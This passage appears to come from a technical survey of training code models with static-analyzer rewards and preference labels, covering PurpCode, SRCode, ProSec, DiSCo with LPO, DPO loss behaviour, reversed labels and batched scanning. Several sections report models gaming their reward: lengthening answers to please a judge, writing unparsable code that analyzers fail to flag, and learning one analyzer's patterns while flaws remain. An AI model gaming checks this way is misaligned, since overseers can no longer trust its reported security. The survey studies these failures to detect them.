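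Because the judge scored thorough answers higher, the refiner's plans and programs grew longer, and some answers repeated themselves until they hit the token limit. The team reduced the reward for long reasoning and later cut the reward by 90% for programs of 800 tokens or more. They also trained another model to write programs that the refiner failed to repair, and added those programs to the training data. The table shows the results on vulnerable programs from the competition's logs. The fix rate is the share of the refiner's answers that CodeGuru passed. Each refiner trained for 1,000 steps unless the table gives another number.

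| Reward | Training data | Fix rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a known repair | Original | 58.5% | 522 |
| Judge | Original | 82.0% | 1,122 |
| Judge, less for long reasoning | Original | 88.0% | 948 |
| Judge, less for long reasoning | With harder programs | 95.3% | 1,046 |
| Judge, less for long reasoning and code | With harder programs | 86.8% | 754 |
| Same, 1,800 steps | With harder programs | 96.3% | 739 |

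CodeGuru supplied both the reward and the fix rate, so the table shows how well each refiner learned to pass CodeGuru's checks. The team tested functional correctness independently by running the refiner on answers to competition-style programming problems. The share of correct answers did not change, whereas an earlier refiner that had only been fine-tuned lowered it by 1.2 percentage points.

The refiner's training also shows that a binary verdict can work on programs with several flaws. Of the harder programs, 84% had more than one type of vulnerability, and a repair received no reward from the judge unless CodeGuru passed all of it. The refiner evidently did not need partial credit, although it had already been trained on worked examples of repairs before reinforcement learning began.

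The team defined the moderating model's functional reward differently because its coding prompts came with tests. An early version of the training had reduced the model's ability to solve programming problems by 10%. The new reward was 1.5 for solving a problem that the previous model had failed, 1 if both models solved it, 0 if both failed, and −1 for failing a problem that the previous model had solved. After the team added this reward, performance on the competition's public coding tests barely fell. Like Wu and colleagues' measure, the reward compares the policy with an earlier version, but it can also give credit for improvement.

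PurpCode and PURPL3PWN3RS both used CodeGuru because the competition scored code security with it, so their choice is not evidence of how companies train commercial code models. Naik and colleagues note that production systems combine more kinds of evidence, including running the code, feeding it random inputs and asking human experts. REAL has co-authors at Microsoft Research, but its paper describes experiments on small open models, not the training of a Microsoft product.

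### Credit for individual lines

All of these rewards apply to a whole answer. A finding includes a line number, so a trainer could instead lower the reward only for the tokens on that line.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SRCode, a method whose token rewards come from a teacher, the 480-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-Coder, rather than from an analyzer. The project uses CodeQL to check the repaired programs in the training data and to grade one of the benchmarks.

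The teacher reads each program that the policy writes and marks the tokens that implement something secure, such as a check that an index is within bounds. Each marked token earns a bonus of 0.2. The teacher also decides whether the program has a vulnerability. If it does, the program gets a penalty that depends on the number and severity of the vulnerabilities, and SRCode spreads this penalty evenly over all tokens. For token *j* in a program of *L* tokens, the reward is

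$$r_j = r_{\text{orig},j} + \underbrace{0.2 \cdot [\,j \text{ is marked secure}\,]}_{\text{bonus}} + \underbrace{\frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L} \cdot [\,\text{program is vulnerable}\,]}_{\text{penalty}}$$

where the brackets equal 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, *r*<sub>global</sub> is negative, and *r*<sub>orig</sub> comes from a separately trained reward model. PPO then estimates an advantage for each token, which GRPO in its basic form does not do.

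Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because a vulnerability rarely comes from a single token and is often something missing, such as a condition the programmer forgot to check. The same difficulty would arise with an analyzer's line numbers. For an SQL injection, Bandit reports the string and CodeQL reports the call that executes it, and these can be on different lines. For a missing authorization check, no existing line is wrong, so any line a rule reported would be arbitrary.

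The bonus could also give a policy more reward for adding visible checks than for removing a serious vulnerability. Quan and colleagues cap the penalty at 0.2. If that cap applies to the whole program, ten marked tokens add 2.0, while a serious vulnerability elsewhere subtracts at most 0.2.

The token rewards helped in their experiments. A 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder produced code that was both correct and secure for 38.5% of the C and C++ tasks in CWEval. The same training without token rewards reached 30.8%, below the 32.7% from fine-tuning alone. CWEval judges programs by running them, so the scoring does not depend on the teacher's judgments. But the token rewards add both a much larger model's judgments and their placement on particular tokens, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Giving the policy the same teacher's verdicts as a single score for each program would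 show how much the placement contributes. The same experiment with an analyzer, comparing a penalty on the flagged line with a penalty on the whole program, would show whether its line numbers are worth using in the reward.

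## Turning findings into preference labels

An analyzer can also label preference pairs for DPO before training begins, an approach called offline training. This requires no reward formula, but any wrong verdict becomes a permanent part of the dataset.

### From answers to pairs

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model.
2. Run the analyzer on every answer.
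3. Discard answers that don't do the task, ideally by running tests.
4. Pair a clean answer with a flagged answer to the same prompt.
5. Train the model to prefer the clean one.

If five of eight working answers are clean and three are flagged, the prompt can supply up to 15 pairs. If all eight are clean, it supplies none.

Both answers in a pair have to pass the tests in step 3. If the clean answer is an empty program, the model learns to write nothing. If the flagged answer is broken, the model may learn to prefer working code over broken code and learn little about security.

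Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, followed nearly this procedure with Pylint, which reports code smells (signs of poor structure) in Python code. They took human solutions to competition-style problems, generated more with three code models, and kept the 120,833 that passed every test. They then made 9,077 pairs, each matching a solution that Pylint flagged with a smell-free solution to the same problem. Competition-style problems rarely give a program the chance to be vulnerable, so sampling would not have worked for security. For their security pairs, they inserted vulnerabilities into working solutions with a technique from ProSec.

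ProSec, which Xu and colleagues first posted in November 2024, predates REAL and PurpCode. It starts from weakness types in MITRE's catalogue and generates coding tasks likely to elicit those weaknesses from the model. These tasks produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as a standard set of coding instructions. ProSec then generates a fix for each vulnerable program and labels the fix as preferred and the vulnerable program as rejected. A second set of pairs, built from ordinary coding instructions, is meant to preserve the model's general ability. ProSec selects pairs for the final dataset using simple heuristics and how the model responds to the pairs during training.

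The labels come from Meta's Insecure Code Detector, which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*. Its 189 rules cover 50 CWEs in eight languages. Some are Semgrep rules and others are plain text patterns, so the detector also works on incomplete code. Bhatt and colleagues labeled 50 model answers per language by hand. Judged against those labels, 96% of the detector's flags were right, and it caught 79% of the insecure answers.

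These figures are far better than those for CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on other model-written code. One likely reason is that Bhatt and colleagues built their prompts from open-source code that the detector had flagged, so the answers tended to involve weaknesses it has rules for. The detector also has an easier task, because it looks for insecure practices, such as using a weak hash function, without trying to establish whether an attacker could exploit them.

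ProSec's dataset was seven times as large as that of SafeCoder, an earlier method that fine-tunes models on real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Models trained with ProSec were 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than SafeCoder's on CyberSecEval. But CyberSecEval grades code with the same detector that labeled ProSec's preference pairs, so independent tests need to confirm the gain.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without a separate reward model. Training minimizes

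$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad r(y) = \beta\,\log\!\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where

- *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the preferred answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose")
- *D* is the dataset of pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it
- π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy, with its current weights θ, writes the whole answer *y*
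- π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training
- β sets how strongly the loss holds the policy to the reference
- σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The quantity *r*(*y*) acts as the reward for an answer and is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to write that answer. The loss falls as the preferred answer's reward rises above the rejected answer's. The analyzer's findings affect the loss only by determining which answer is *y<sub>w</sub>* and which is *y<sub>l</sub>*, so a critical finding has no more weight than a minor one.

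For `show_user`, the two answers differ in one line:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))   # preferred
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")     # rejected
```

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose the parameterized version later becomes twice as probable as it was and the f-string version half as probable. With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's effect on the update is proportional to σ of the same expression with its sign reversed, so a pair affects the policy less as the policy gets better at separating its two answers. In this example, that weight falls from 0.5 to 0.465.

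The loss depends only on how the two answers compare, so it can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less likely. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model writes the preferred answer with probability 0.3, the rejected one with 0.2, and a third with 0.5. Training can minimize the loss by moving these to 0.2, 0 and 0.8. They also saw the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely when they trained small code models with DPO. If the third answer is a vulnerable form of `show_user` that the analyzer never flags, the policy can end up less secure than it started, even though every label was right.

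Plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers does not have this problem, and it worked much better in their experiments. With the Pylint pairs, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's working solutions that had no code smells rose from 82.1% to 94.8% with fine-tuning, but only to 84.9% with DPO. With the security pairs, the model's security rate rose from 70.2% to 86.8% with fine-tuning and to 71.9% with DPO. Using DPO after fine-tuning gave 86.4%. Trainers who label pairs with an analyzer should therefore compare DPO with this simpler method.

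A model trained with DPO also learns only the differences that the pairs contain. *Tuning LLM in secure code generation* (Shaikhelislamov, Varetsa and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and reports a 20% reduction in errors, including syntax errors and vulnerabilities. The training pairs came from an existing dataset of correct and incorrect code. The paper used Svace, a static analyzer developed at Shaikhelislamov's institute, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS), to grade the results but not to label the pairs.

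The 20% reduction seems to come from 376 tasks on which the share of answers with a critical Svace finding fell from 30.6% to 24.2%. Shaikhelislamov and colleagues do not say how many of those findings concerned security. They also report the share of vulnerable programs in each of eight languages. The average hardly changed, from 36.4% before training to 36.5% after, though the share fell from 41.0% to 38.3% in C and rose from 36.4% to 42.6% in PHP. The published figures therefore give no evidence that any of the 20% reduction concerns security.

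### Limiting the loss to the tokens that differ

Most of the tokens in a secure program and its vulnerable counterpart are the same. In the `show_user` pair, everything before the query is identical, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. The `return` statement after the query is also identical, but it doesn't cancel exactly, because the model assigns it a different probability after each version of the query. Training therefore also adjusts the probability of the `return` statement, which has nothing to do with the vulnerability.

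Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, argue that these shared tokens weaken the signal from the few that matter. Their method, Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), leaves them out of the comparison. It builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. LPO compares the answers with

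$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_t m_{w,t}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_t m_{l,t}\log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})$$

and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma) + \alpha\sum_t (1-m_{w,t})\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})\right]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>w,t</sub>*) is the probability of token *t* of the preferred answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, and |*y<sub>w</sub>*| is the answer's length. The mask *m<sub>w,t</sub>* is 1 if the token counts as relevant to security and 0 otherwise. The margin γ is how far Δ must rise before the first part of the loss becomes small. The second part, weighted by α, is ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining tokens of the preferred answer.

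Hasan and colleagues make the masks by comparing the two programs token by token and marking whatever appears in only one of them. This selects 26.1% of the tokens in the average secure program and 15.6% in the average insecure one. For `show_user`, the mask would cover the placeholder and the separate value in one version, and the `f`, the quotation marks and the braces in the other. It would also cover a renamed variable, since the comparison marks every difference, whether or not it matters for security. The method does not use the analyzers' line numbers.

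Hasan and colleagues used the analyzers earlier, when building the dataset, DiSCo. They collected 534 descriptions of security issues from MITRE's site and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, and combined them with 75 Python libraries. They drew 10,000 prompts from these combinations and, for each, had GPT-4o write a vulnerable program, a secure version with minimal changes, and a short explanation of both. CodeQL and Bandit flagged 37.4% of the supposedly secure versions. They sent those findings back to GPT-4o and asked it to repair the code, after which the analyzers still flagged 12.7%.

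DiSCo has 9,987 pairs covering 431 CWEs. GPT-4o decides which program is preferred, and the analyzers only help to correct that program. This avoids reversed labels when an analyzer is wrong, but the paper describes no test that the two programs do the same thing and no scan to confirm that the rejected one is vulnerable. The pairs also cover many more weaknesses than the analyzers can check. CodeQL's extended suite covers about 200 CWEs across all its languages, so for many of the 431, a clean scan of the secure version is little evidence that the weakness is absent.

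Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned each model to write the explanation followed by the secure program, then applied LPO. The table shows results for StarCoder2-7B. The first column is the share of valid programs that CodeQL or Bandit flagged on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python prompts. The second is the share of answers that passed the tests on HumanEval-X, an ordinary programming benchmark.

| Training | Flagged | Passes tests |
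|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the fine-tuning term | 8.0% | 27.4% |

As in Yin and colleagues' experiments, DPO did not improve on fine-tuning. LPO cut the flagged share by almost two thirds and had the lowest share in 15 of the 16 combinations of four models and four security benchmarks. The last row shows how the flagged share can be misleading. Without the fine-tuning term, models learned to write incoherent or unparsable code, which analyzers can fail to flag.

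LPO made some models less likely to write working code. Mistral-7B passed 37.1% of the HumanEval-X tests after fine-tuning but only 28.7% after LPO. The method was also less successful with SQL injection than with most other common weaknesses. SafeCoder's version of StarCoder2 eliminated the SQL injection findings, but LPO's did not. Because CodeQL and Bandit both corrected the training data and graded the results, some of the improvement may come from models learning which forms of code these two tools accept.

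### What wrong verdicts do to pairs

Suppose a trainer has 1,000 prompts, each with one secure and one vulnerable answer, and uses an analyzer to find out which is which. There are four possible results:

- The analyzer flags only the vulnerable answer, and the pair is right.
- It flags only the secure answer, and the pair is reversed. This takes two errors, a false positive on one answer and a false negative on the other.
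- It passes both, so there is no pair.
- It flags both, and again there is no pair.

The table shows this for three analyzers, assuming that errors on the two answers are independent. The CodeQL rates were measured on CWEval, and the Semgrep rates are the ones *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* reports for C and C++. Bhatt and colleagues give no false positive rate for the Insecure Code Detector, but it would be about 2% if a third of their hand-labeled answers were insecure.

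| Analyzer | True / false positive rate | Right | Reversed | Both pass | Both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure Code Detector | 79% / 2% | 774 | 4 | 206 | 16 |
| CodeQL | 33.58% / 17.95% | 276 | 119 | 545 | 60 |
| Semgrep | 46.5% / 47.9% | 242 | 256 | 279 | 223 |

CodeQL produces 395 pairs from the 1,000 prompts, and 30% of them are reversed. Slightly more than half of Semgrep's pairs are reversed, so a model trained on them would learn nothing useful about security.

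The number of right pairs minus the number of reversed ones is always 1,000 times Youden's index, or 156 for CodeQL, even if the errors are not independent. Trainers can therefore get fewer reversed pairs by using answers that are nearly identical except for the fix. A rule that fires on something the two answers share will flag both, so the trainer loses that pair instead of getting a reversed one. In the extreme case, CodeQL would produce 156 right pairs and no reversed ones. This favors making pairs by repairing a program, as ProSec and DiSCo do, over matching two unrelated answers.

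In practice, the trainer doesn't know that each prompt has one answer of each kind. If half of all answers are vulnerable and the trainer pairs clean ones with flagged ones at random, CodeQL's rates give roughly this mixture in every 1,000 pairs:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Vulnerable | 360 |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | 290 |
| Secure | Secure | 190 |
| Vulnerable | Secure | 160 |

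The preferred answer is vulnerable in 450 of the pairs. In 290 of those, the rejected answer is also vulnerable, so the model learns to replace a vulnerability that CodeQL detects with one that CodeQL misses. In another 190 pairs, both answers are secure, and the model learns to avoid secure code that CodeQL wrongly flags.

As with rewards, reversed pairs do more harm when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the dataset compares the same two forms of a query many times, and 70% of the labels favor the secure form. The DPO loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. There, each correct pair has a gradient weight of 0.3 and each reversed pair a weight of 0.7, so the two groups balance. With β = 0.1, this means the odds of the secure form over the vulnerable one have grown nearly 5,000-fold. Random errors, even at this rate, leave a strong preference for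 secure code. But if the analyzer always passes one vulnerable form and always flags its secure alternative, every label for those two forms is reversed, and the loss keeps falling as the policy moves toward the vulnerable one.

Hasan and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by training StarCoder2 on different versions of DiSCo:

| Version of the dataset | "Secure" programs still flagged | Trained model's programs flagged | Passes tests |
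|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round of repair | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One round, flagged pairs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three rounds of repair | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

The first round of repair made a large difference. Removing the remaining flagged pairs did not, perhaps because many were false positives or had other useful differences. Two more rounds made the model slightly worse on both measures, because GPT-4o responded to the findings with overcomplicated code. The experiment covers only the errors that CodeQL and Bandit can detect, so a vulnerable program that both tools passed counts as a good example in all four versions.

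### Scanning once or scanning continuously

Offline labeling makes slow analyzers practical. For example, 10,000 prompts with eight answers each require 80,000 scans. At 30 seconds per scan, 100 processors finish in under seven hours, before the expensive training hardware is in use. The trainer can then reuse the labels to try another value of β or another loss. In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new programs throughout training, so each update has to wait for the analyzer, and a second training run needs new scans.

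A fixed dataset also leaves time to improve the labels. The trainer can add a second analyzer, run attacks against the programs, or have someone read a sample of the pairs and remove a rule that causes many reversals. With an online reward, the same rule may have influenced thousands of updates before anyone notices. When the analyzer is updated, the trainer can rescan the stored answers and see which labels change.

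The disadvantage is that preference labels become outdated as the model being trained changes. Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from the model that wrote the answers or, if that isn't possible, first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that the pairs resemble what the policy would write. DiSCo's programs come from GPT-4o, so models trained on them need this fine-tuning first. When Hasan and colleagues skipped it, StarCoder2's score on HumanEval-X fell from 38.9% to 35.5%, while the share of its programs that were flagged barely changed.

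Even pairs from the policy's own answers become less relevant as it learns. Once it has stopped writing f-string queries, more pairs about f-strings teach it little. If it has started to build queries with `.format()` instead, which is just as unsafe, the dataset may contain no pair with that form as the rejected answer. An online reward would penalize the new form as soon as it appeared, provided the analyzer has a rule for it. Without such a rule, online training rewards the policy for the new form every time. Offline training gives no such reward, although DPO can still shift probability toward forms that are in none of the pairs.

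A trainer can combine the two approaches by repeatedly sampling from the updated policy, scanning the new answers, building new pairs and training again. Wu and colleagues instead combine them by training a reward model on existing vulnerability datasets and using it to score the current policy's output, though the reward model's training data still dates from before the policy began to change.

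## Running an analyzer fast enough for training

With an online reward, every update has to wait for the analyzer, which leaves the expensive training hardware idle. Labeling preference pairs in advance avoids this wait, but a trainer who wants an online reward has to reduce scanning time.

### How many verdicts a run needs

Le and colleagues trained on the 655 tasks from REAL, and Wu and colleagues trained on about 24,000 prompts. The last row of the table uses an illustrative analysis time of 5 seconds per program.

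| | Le and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per step | 64 | 256 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 8 | 10 |
| Verdicts per step | 512 | 2,560 |
| Passes through the prompts | 50 | 5 |
| Verdicts per run | 262,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Processor-hours at 5 seconds each | 364 | about 1,670 |

With 64 processors for scanning, the first setup's eight graphics processors would sit idle for 40 seconds per step, or 5.7 hours over the whole run. The second setup would wait 200 seconds per step, or 26 hours in total.

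Experiments usually take more than one run. Le and colleagues compared six security rewards, three of which include REAL's detector, on two model sizes with three random seeds each. That makes 18 runs with the detector and about 4.7 million verdicts.

### Where the time goes

A scan can have up to five stages:

1. The operating system starts the analyzer.
2. The analyzer loads its rules. Semgrep may also have to download them, unless the trainer keeps a local copy.
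3. For some languages, a compiler builds the program.
4. The analyzer parses the code. CodeQL also writes the result to a database.
5. The rules or queries run, and the analyzer writes a report.

Bandit requires the least computation and CodeQL the most. CodeQL has to create a database even for a ten-line function, and its data-flow queries require much more computation than Bandit's tests.

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) timed several tools on seven projects. GPT-4.1 read the same code and looked for vulnerabilities.

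| Tool | Fastest | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 187 s | 208 s | 197 s |
| SonarQube | 30 s | 40 s | 35 s |
| Snyk Code | 14 s | 27 s | 21 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 s | 18 s | 9 s |

The paper suggests that CodeQL is slow because GitHub designed it for automated checks on whole projects, where developers will wait longer for a deeper analysis. At 197 seconds per scan, the 512 verdicts for one training step would take 28 hours of scanning. That figure is probably too high, since a single generated function should take less time to scan than a project, but it is still a good reason not to start CodeQL separately for every rollout.

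The narrow range of CodeQL's scan times is more useful to a trainer than the average. Its slowest scan took only 11% longer than its fastest, and according to the paper, the amount of code made little difference to any tool's time for changes of typical size. Most of each scan's time therefore seems to be fixed overhead.

The fixed cost determines how much a trainer can save by scanning programs together. Suppose a scan takes *a* seconds to get going and *b* more seconds for each program. Scanning *n* programs separately takes *n*(*a* + *b*) seconds of processor time. Putting them into *k* groups and scanning each group once takes

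$$k\,a + n\,b$$

If the 5 seconds in the first table include 4.9 seconds of fixed overhead and 0.1 seconds for the program itself, scanning 512 programs separately takes 2,560 seconds of processor time. Scanning them in eight batches of 64 takes 8 × 4.9 + 512 × 0.1 = 90 seconds, or about 11 seconds if the batches run in parallel on eight processors. Over the whole run, batching reduces processor time from 364 hours to about 13.

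A trainer can estimate both numbers by timing a scan of one program and a scan of 100. The difference between the two times, divided by 99, is *b*. If a scan of 500 programs takes much longer than expected from these numbers, the analyzer is doing extra work on large codebases, and smaller groups are better.

### How PurpCode scans a batch

Liu and colleagues ran into the fixed cost while building PurpCode. Their first version, which used existing training software, started a separate process for each response. The processes ran at the same time, but each one had to start the analyzer again, and the slowdown was unacceptable. They replaced this with a batched calculation:

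1. The policy writes its responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The training software starts the checks that do not need the analyzer, such as unit tests and judgments by a language model, and lets them run in the background.
3. It divides the code that needs scanning into groups with similar total numbers of lines.
4. It packs each group together as if the snippets were files in one repository, and submits the group to CodeGuru as a single request.
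5. When the scans finish, it collects the results of the background checks and calculates the rewards.

With this method, CodeGuru analyzed thousands of snippets in less than a minute.

The groups should be balanced by lines because the step can't finish until the slowest group does. For example, suppose a batch has two snippets of 300 lines followed by four of 40. Splitting them in that order into two groups of three puts 640 lines in one group and 120 in the other. Putting one long snippet and two short ones in each group gives both 380 lines. If scanning time grows in proportion to the number of lines, the part of the wait that depends on line count falls by about 40%.

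Running the other checks alongside the scan also saves a lot of time, because only 78,000 of the 143,000 prompts in PurpCode's reinforcement learning data are about code security. The rest cover ordinary programming, security knowledge and requests for help with attacks, so their answers need tests or a judge. Liu and colleagues also used a smaller judge in training (32 billion parameters) than in evaluation (70 billion).

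With scanning times this short, the analyzer no longer takes most of the time in a training step. Training the 14-billion-parameter model took an average of 611 seconds per step on a server with Nvidia H200 processors. A one-minute scan would be about a tenth of that.

The 611 seconds also depend on how PurpCode chooses the number of prompts to sample. An earlier method, DAPO, samples a batch, discards the prompts whose rollouts all earned the same reward, and repeats this until it has enough useful prompts. Each repetition restarts generation and scoring, which adds their start-up time to the step again. With DAPO's method, a step took 694 seconds. DAPO also discards any useful prompts beyond the number it needs, which in this experiment came to 6,600 of 43,500.

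### Keeping packed programs apart

Packing relies on a program getting the same verdict in a group as it would alone. Liu and colleagues do not discuss how this might fail, but there are at least three ways it could.

File names can clash because many rollouts for the same prompt will suggest the same one, such as `app.py`. If the software writes them all to one folder, each file overwrites the previous one, and the analyzer checks only the last. Giving every rollout its own folder and a unique file name prevents this. The names should be neutral, since some tools skip folders with names like `tests` by default. In C, functions in different files normally share one namespace, so two rollouts that both define `find_user` can clash even if their file names differ.

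Data can also appear to flow from one program into another. Suppose one rollout consists of a web handler that imports a database helper and passes text from the request to it:

```python
from db import find_user

@app.route("/user")
def show_user():
    return jsonify(find_user(request.args["name"]))
```

The rollout does not include `db.py`, but another rollout in the same folder does, and its `find_user` builds the query with an f-string. CodeQL can then connect the two and report an SQL injection that neither rollout contains in full. The second rollout would pass if analyzed alone, because its `name` is just a parameter. Its reward therefore depends on which other programs are in the group.

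Rollouts for the same prompt are the most likely to use matching names, so it helps to scan them in different groups. With 64 prompts and eight rollouts each, eight groups can each contain one rollout per prompt. If a scan fails, every prompt loses one rollout, and GRPO can still compare the other seven. If each prompt's rollouts were kept together, a failed scan would remove all the rollouts for eight prompts.

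The third problem is that one broken program can stop the scan for its whole group. If 2% of programs have this effect and each group contains 64, about 73% of the groups will fail. Parsing every program first removes most such programs. When a group still fails, the software can split it in half, scan both halves, and keep splitting whichever half fails. Finding a single bad program among 64 then takes at most 12 extra scans, compared with 64 if the software scans each program separately.

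Some simple checks can catch all three problems:

- Before training, scan a few hundred programs both separately and in groups, and investigate every verdict that differs. Then shuffle the groups and repeat.
- Add one program with a known vulnerability to every group. If the analyzer doesn't flag it, discard the group's results.
- Compare the list of files that went into the scan with the list that the analyzer says it processed.

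The last check is necessary because reports mainly list findings. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), which compares code from several models, used a form of packing for evaluation. It built one CodeQL database per model from all of that model's code, ran the queries and used a Python script to extract the findings from the report. Such a script can match findings to snippets by file name, but a snippet without findings may be either clean or missing from the database.

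### Code that does not compile

PurpCode can pack programs much more easily than a project in C could, because Python needs no compilation. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) ran CodeQL on C and C++ code from ten models and could analyze only the files that compiled. The others failed to compile because of syntax errors, unsupported libraries or code written for a different platform. Some files contained no generated code.

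These failures should affect the reward differently. A syntax error is the policy's mistake, so a low functional score is appropriate. A missing library may only mean that the trainer did not install it, and penalizing the program would then teach the policy to avoid a library that works. The training software can usually separate the two cases by using the compiler's error message.

Code fragments are also difficult to analyze. Many prompts ask for one function, and a correct answer may leave out the headers, type definitions and other functions it relies on. *The Language of Security* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects security, added the missing parts to each snippet before scanning it with CodeQL. In training, every rollout for a prompt should get the same additions. Otherwise, GRPO may reward one rollout over another because of code the policy did not write.

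CodeQL can also analyze some compiled languages without building the program. This makes fragments easier to scan but gives CodeQL less information about types and libraries, so the trainer would have to measure its error rates again in this mode.

### Recording scans that fail

Any time limit on scans will leave some of them unfinished. The training software needs to record the programs in those scans as having no verdict, so that it does not count them as clean.

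*The Language of Security* counts successfully analyzed snippets separately from vulnerable ones, which makes a large difference when many scans fail. If CodeQL analyzes 60 of 100 snippets and flags 12, the vulnerable share is 20% of analyzed snippets but only 12% of all snippets. A model could appear to improve on the second measure by writing more code that CodeQL can't process.

Rescanning a program after a failed scan helps to find the cause. If the program failed in a group but gets a verdict when the analyzer scans it alone, the problem was probably the group or an overloaded machine. If it fails again with a longer time limit, the program itself is probably responsible. The trainer should track the share of programs that fail again. A rise from 1% to 10% suggests that the policy's code has changed in a way that the analyzer can't handle, and leaving those rollouts out of the updates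 would exclude a large part of what the policy now writes.

### Avoiding unnecessary scans

An analyzer's verdicts are repeatable, so the training software can store and reuse them. It needs to store each verdict under a hash of the code, along with the analyzer's version, settings and rule set. Otherwise it would keep using old verdicts after an analyzer upgrade.

The number of scans this avoids depends on how often the policy writes exactly the same program again. In Le and colleagues' setup, the policy writes 400 programs per task during training, and repetition is likely to increase as the policy settles on a preferred solution. If 30% of the programs were repeats, the number of scans would fall from 262,000 to about 183,000. Removing comments and standardizing the formatting before the scan would produce more matches.

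Storing verdicts can make some errors permanent. If a program timed out because a machine was busy, storing that result would exclude the program for the rest of training. If the analyzer flagged a program because of another one in its group, storing that verdict would preserve the false positive. The software should therefore store only completed verdicts, and only after the trainer has checked that packing programs into groups does not change them.

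Le and colleagues save time in a similar way with FALCON's attacks. Writing new attacks at every training step would be slow, so they had a language model write a fixed set for each task beforehand. They warn that the policy may specialize in withstanding those particular attacks. An analyzer's rules are also fixed, so a policy trained on its verdicts could specialize in satisfying those particular rules.

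A trainer can also use a fast analyzer for the reward and a slow one for occasional checks. Sijwali and Saha used Bandit in their reward, and a trainer with a similar setup could run CodeQL on 200 new programs every 50 steps. Over the roughly 500 steps in Le and colleagues' setup, CodeQL would scan about 2,000 programs instead of 262,000, and it can scan each set of 200 together.

These checks can reveal a problem early enough to fix it. For example, if Bandit's flag rate falls from 30% to 5% while CodeQL's stays at 20%, the policy has probably learned to avoid Bandit's patterns without removing the flaws that CodeQL detects. The trainer can then read the programs that only CodeQL flags and add a fast rule for what they have in common.

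If the slow analyzer's findings need to affect the reward directly, it can scan only the programs that the fast one passes. This gives the same verdicts as running both analyzers on every program and rejecting any program that either one flags. But it saves little time late in training, when the fast analyzer passes nearly every program.

### Replacing the analyzer with a reward model

Wu and colleagues argue that static analyzers are unsuitable for online reinforcement learning. Their system, SecCoderX, uses an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the rollouts instead. They give three reasons:

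- Analyzers support a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, so they miss vulnerabilities outside it.
- Tools such as CodeQL are too slow for thousands of rollouts per step.
- Many analyzers need code that compiles, while coding prompts often ask for a single function.

PurpCode is a good reply to the second point. Wu and colleagues' setup needs 2,560 verdicts per step, and CodeGuru produced thousands in under a minute after Liu and colleagues packed the code samples together. But that result is for one analyzer and for Python, so it doesn't show that CodeQL would be as fast. Packing also doesn't improve coverage or help with C code that won't compile.

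A reward model also takes compute to run. SecCoderX's model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it wrote 1,000 tokens per program, a training step with 2,560 programs would require 2.56 million tokens. Generating them takes the same kind of expensive hardware as training, whereas an analyzer can run on ordinary processors.

Wu and colleagues also compared their model directly with analyzers on vulnerability datasets, using two hardware configurations. They plotted execution time against the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, and report that the analyzers were slower and less accurate with similar computing resources.

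F1 is a poor measure of a reward signal, though, because a judge that flags nearly everything gets a high score. If half of the programs are vulnerable, flagging all of them gives a precision of 50%, a true positive rate of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such a judge. SecCoderX's reward model has an average F1 score of 67.9.

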